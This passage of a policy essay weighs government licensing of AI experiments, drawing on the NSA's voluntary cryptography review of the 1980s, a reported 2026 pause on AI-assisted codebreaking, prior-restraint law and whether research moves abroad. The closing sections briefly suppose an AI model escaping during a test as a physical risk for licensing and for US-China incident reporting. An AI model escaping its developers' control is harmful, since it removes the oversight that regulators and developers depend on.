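Inman first sought a law restricting cryptographic research, but the proposal made no progress in Congress. A group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's lawyer then looked for a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors could choose to send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, but was free to ignore the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented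 because he thought a voluntary system might be a step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA raised concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how they were resolved.

The conditions for this apparent success were unusually good. Only a few dozen researchers worked in the field, publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA knew the subject better than anyone. Researchers also submitted finished papers, so they didn't have to wait for review before doing the research. Even so, the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. In *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Pierce (1984) judged that the voluntary system had already failed. He wanted Congress to replace the arms export rules, which the government could also use to control publication, with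 limited review. The voluntary system lasted about a decade and, as Inman recalled, "fell apart" once cryptography had too many uses.

The NSA did review some research before it began, because the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science, sent it grant applications. One came from Ron Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, a method that later secured most encrypted internet traffic. According to an internal NSA history, the application "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

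The best-qualified reviewers in the world, in a tiny field, missed the project they would most have wanted to stop, and they would have been wrong to stop it. Inman said decades later that if he had the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could get strong encryption to the companies that needed it. An authority that licenses AI experiments should expect to miss important projects and to misjudge the value of their results.

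### The pause of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear was that China would steal the work.

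Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had been on hold since October, and both said Google's research had stopped in November.

The NSA is also considering rules that would go further. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

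On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They didn't mention a pause, but they planned to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

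Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, objects to slowing the research, though she wants researchers to be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems in use. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that such care is different from delaying the discoveries themselves, because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. People trust a code after experts have spent years failing to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though it isn't obvious that either policy would benefit it.

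The joint statement contains some evidence for her view. If two companies can find weaknesses separately within months, a third, possibly outside the US, may be able to as well. One of the Reuters sources noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. The comparison shows how quickly a pause could erode a lead if rivals carry on, although a general lead of 90 days isn't the same as a lead in cryptography.

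The government's case rests on the time needed to replace old encryption. If a working attack leaks, every bank, hospital and ministry still using that encryption is exposed, and a few months could greatly increase the number that have switched. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to make these decisions. A pause with a published end date, tied to the move to new standards, would be fairly easy to defend.

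The pause as reported has no such date, and it covers a whole subject. Deciding case by case would do better, because a reviewer could delay attacks on the old codes and allow attacks on the new ones, while a blanket pause stops both. Attacking the old codes produces dangerous knowledge about systems that people are about to abandon, but experts should be attacking the new ones before the whole internet depends on them. Anthropic published AI-assisted work of this second kind on 30 November, about a family of codes behind some of the new standards, and Goldwasser thinks the scientific community should take it seriously.

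### When does a licence become censorship?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", which stops someone from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. Requiring a licence for an experiment restricts action, but scientists run experiments to find things out and tell others, so a rule about experiments can become a rule about speech.

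In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) compare two policies. One requires government approval before a company trains or releases a model. The other classifies AI research, so that publishing it would be like publishing a military secret. They think the first would probably survive in court because, if it counted as a restraint on speech at all, it would be an "administrative" prior restraint with proper procedures. The second would be a "classic" prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional and allow only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

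Mark and Scher rely partly on a case from the 1990s, in which Daniel Bernstein sued the US government because he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal court agreed that his code was speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open, but later courts have tended to protect code as far as it communicates ideas to people. Mark and Scher conclude that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read.

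Both want strong controls on AI, and Scher works at MIRI, which wants to ban most frontier training. Their doubts about classifying research are therefore stronger evidence than their confidence about approving models.

The distinction between conduct and speech is clear for most conditions an AI licence might contain. An order to keep a model off the internet, limit its training or delete its weights restricts conduct. Requiring scientists to show the authority a paper before publishing it restricts speech, as does banning them from describing a training method at a conference. A licensing law could avoid most of the problems with restricting speech by leaving publication out. British embryo law largely does this, requiring scientists to get permission to edit an embryo's genes but not to write about the results.

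The distinction fails in cryptography. When a model searches for a flaw in a code, the whole experiment is mathematics, and its only product is an idea. If an official refuses permission because the answer would be dangerous to know, a court might reasonably treat the refusal as an attempt to suppress the answer. The NSA's proposed first look at findings would be even closer to the review of papers that Pierce considered unconstitutional in 1984. Pierce's main reason was that the export rules of the time didn't guarantee that a court would check the decision.

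Mark and Scher may underestimate a further problem, which is who bears the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. An experiment licence normally puts the burden on the applicant, who has to show that the work is safe. If a court decided that training a model was a form of speech, it might strike down this requirement even if the licensing authority met every deadline. A court is more likely to accept a licence that depends on physical risks, such as whether a model can escape, than one that depends on what researchers might learn.

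Licensing would require Congress to pass a law. Mark and Scher think courts would not let an agency build a licensing system for AI from its existing powers, and they worry that the normal rulemaking process is too slow for the technology. Compliance with the request to pause cryptography research was voluntary, so the request did not need a new law or a formal rule, and no court has examined it.

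### Does research move when the rules change?

Rules have led some embryo researchers to move, though not always to the country with the fewest rules. In 2001, the biologist Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge, England, while the US government was deciding whether to restrict funding for work on human embryonic stem cells. Britain required a licence for embryo research but also funded it. Scientists may prefer strict rules that clearly permit their work to looser ones that could change after the next election.

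President Bush did restrict the funding that August. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used similar research as a control to estimate how much Americans would have published in the field without the policy. Actual output was 35% to 40% lower. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and researchers at elite universities and those with partners abroad led the recovery. That fits the worry about small groups, since scientists at less prominent institutions had fewer ways round the rule. The policy withheld money but didn't ban anything, so a licence might have different effects.

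Fertility treatment offers a clearer example of work moving abroad to avoid restrictions. In 2016 a New York doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a baby after mitochondrial donation, which American law effectively blocks. His team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. Britain was by then setting up a system to license the same treatment.

The evidence on pathogens is weaker. The NIH grant that supported work in Wuhan began in June 2014, before the American pause that October, which some people suggest pushed risky virus research to Wuhan. The pause therefore can't explain why the collaboration started.

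A frontier training run is harder to move abroad than an embryologist's research because it needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and people who know how to keep it all working. New data centres take time to build, and the United States can restrict exports of the chips. But a company that already has data centres in several countries could move a run between them without relocating its engineers, so it could easily avoid a licence that applied only to machines in the United States. Congress could prevent this by applying the law to American companies wherever they train.

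Britain would find that harder, because most frontier developers are American and could do the work elsewhere. If Britain required a strict licence, it might lose some research without making anyone safer, unless the United States required a similar one.

Researchers can move small experiments almost anywhere, because they can rent a few chips abroad in an afternoon and send the model weights there as a file. Licensing would therefore work best on large runs and worst on cheap tests for dangerous capabilities.

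Work can also shift abroad without anybody moving, if a foreign rival does what a domestic company is not allowed to do. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made this objection to the NSA's plans, telling Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He is probably right about mathematics, because someone who learns that a weakness exists can look for it independently. His objection applies less to frontier models, since a rival who hears that one exists still needs the chips to build another.

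AI companies also employ foreign experts, and a rule requiring American security clearances would exclude many of them. One of the Reuters sources said some cryptographers could lose access to their own work. Anyone who lost access would have a reason to leave.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An agreement between the United States and China would remove much of the incentive to move risky work elsewhere, but the two countries are far from an agreement that covers experiments. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should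 stay under human control, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

None of this requires either government to approve a training run, let alone inspect the other's. The incident channel may be the most useful part for now. If each country told the other when a model escaped during a test, both would learn which experiments were dangerous and have a much better basis for agreeing on a short list of experiments that neither would allow without a licence.
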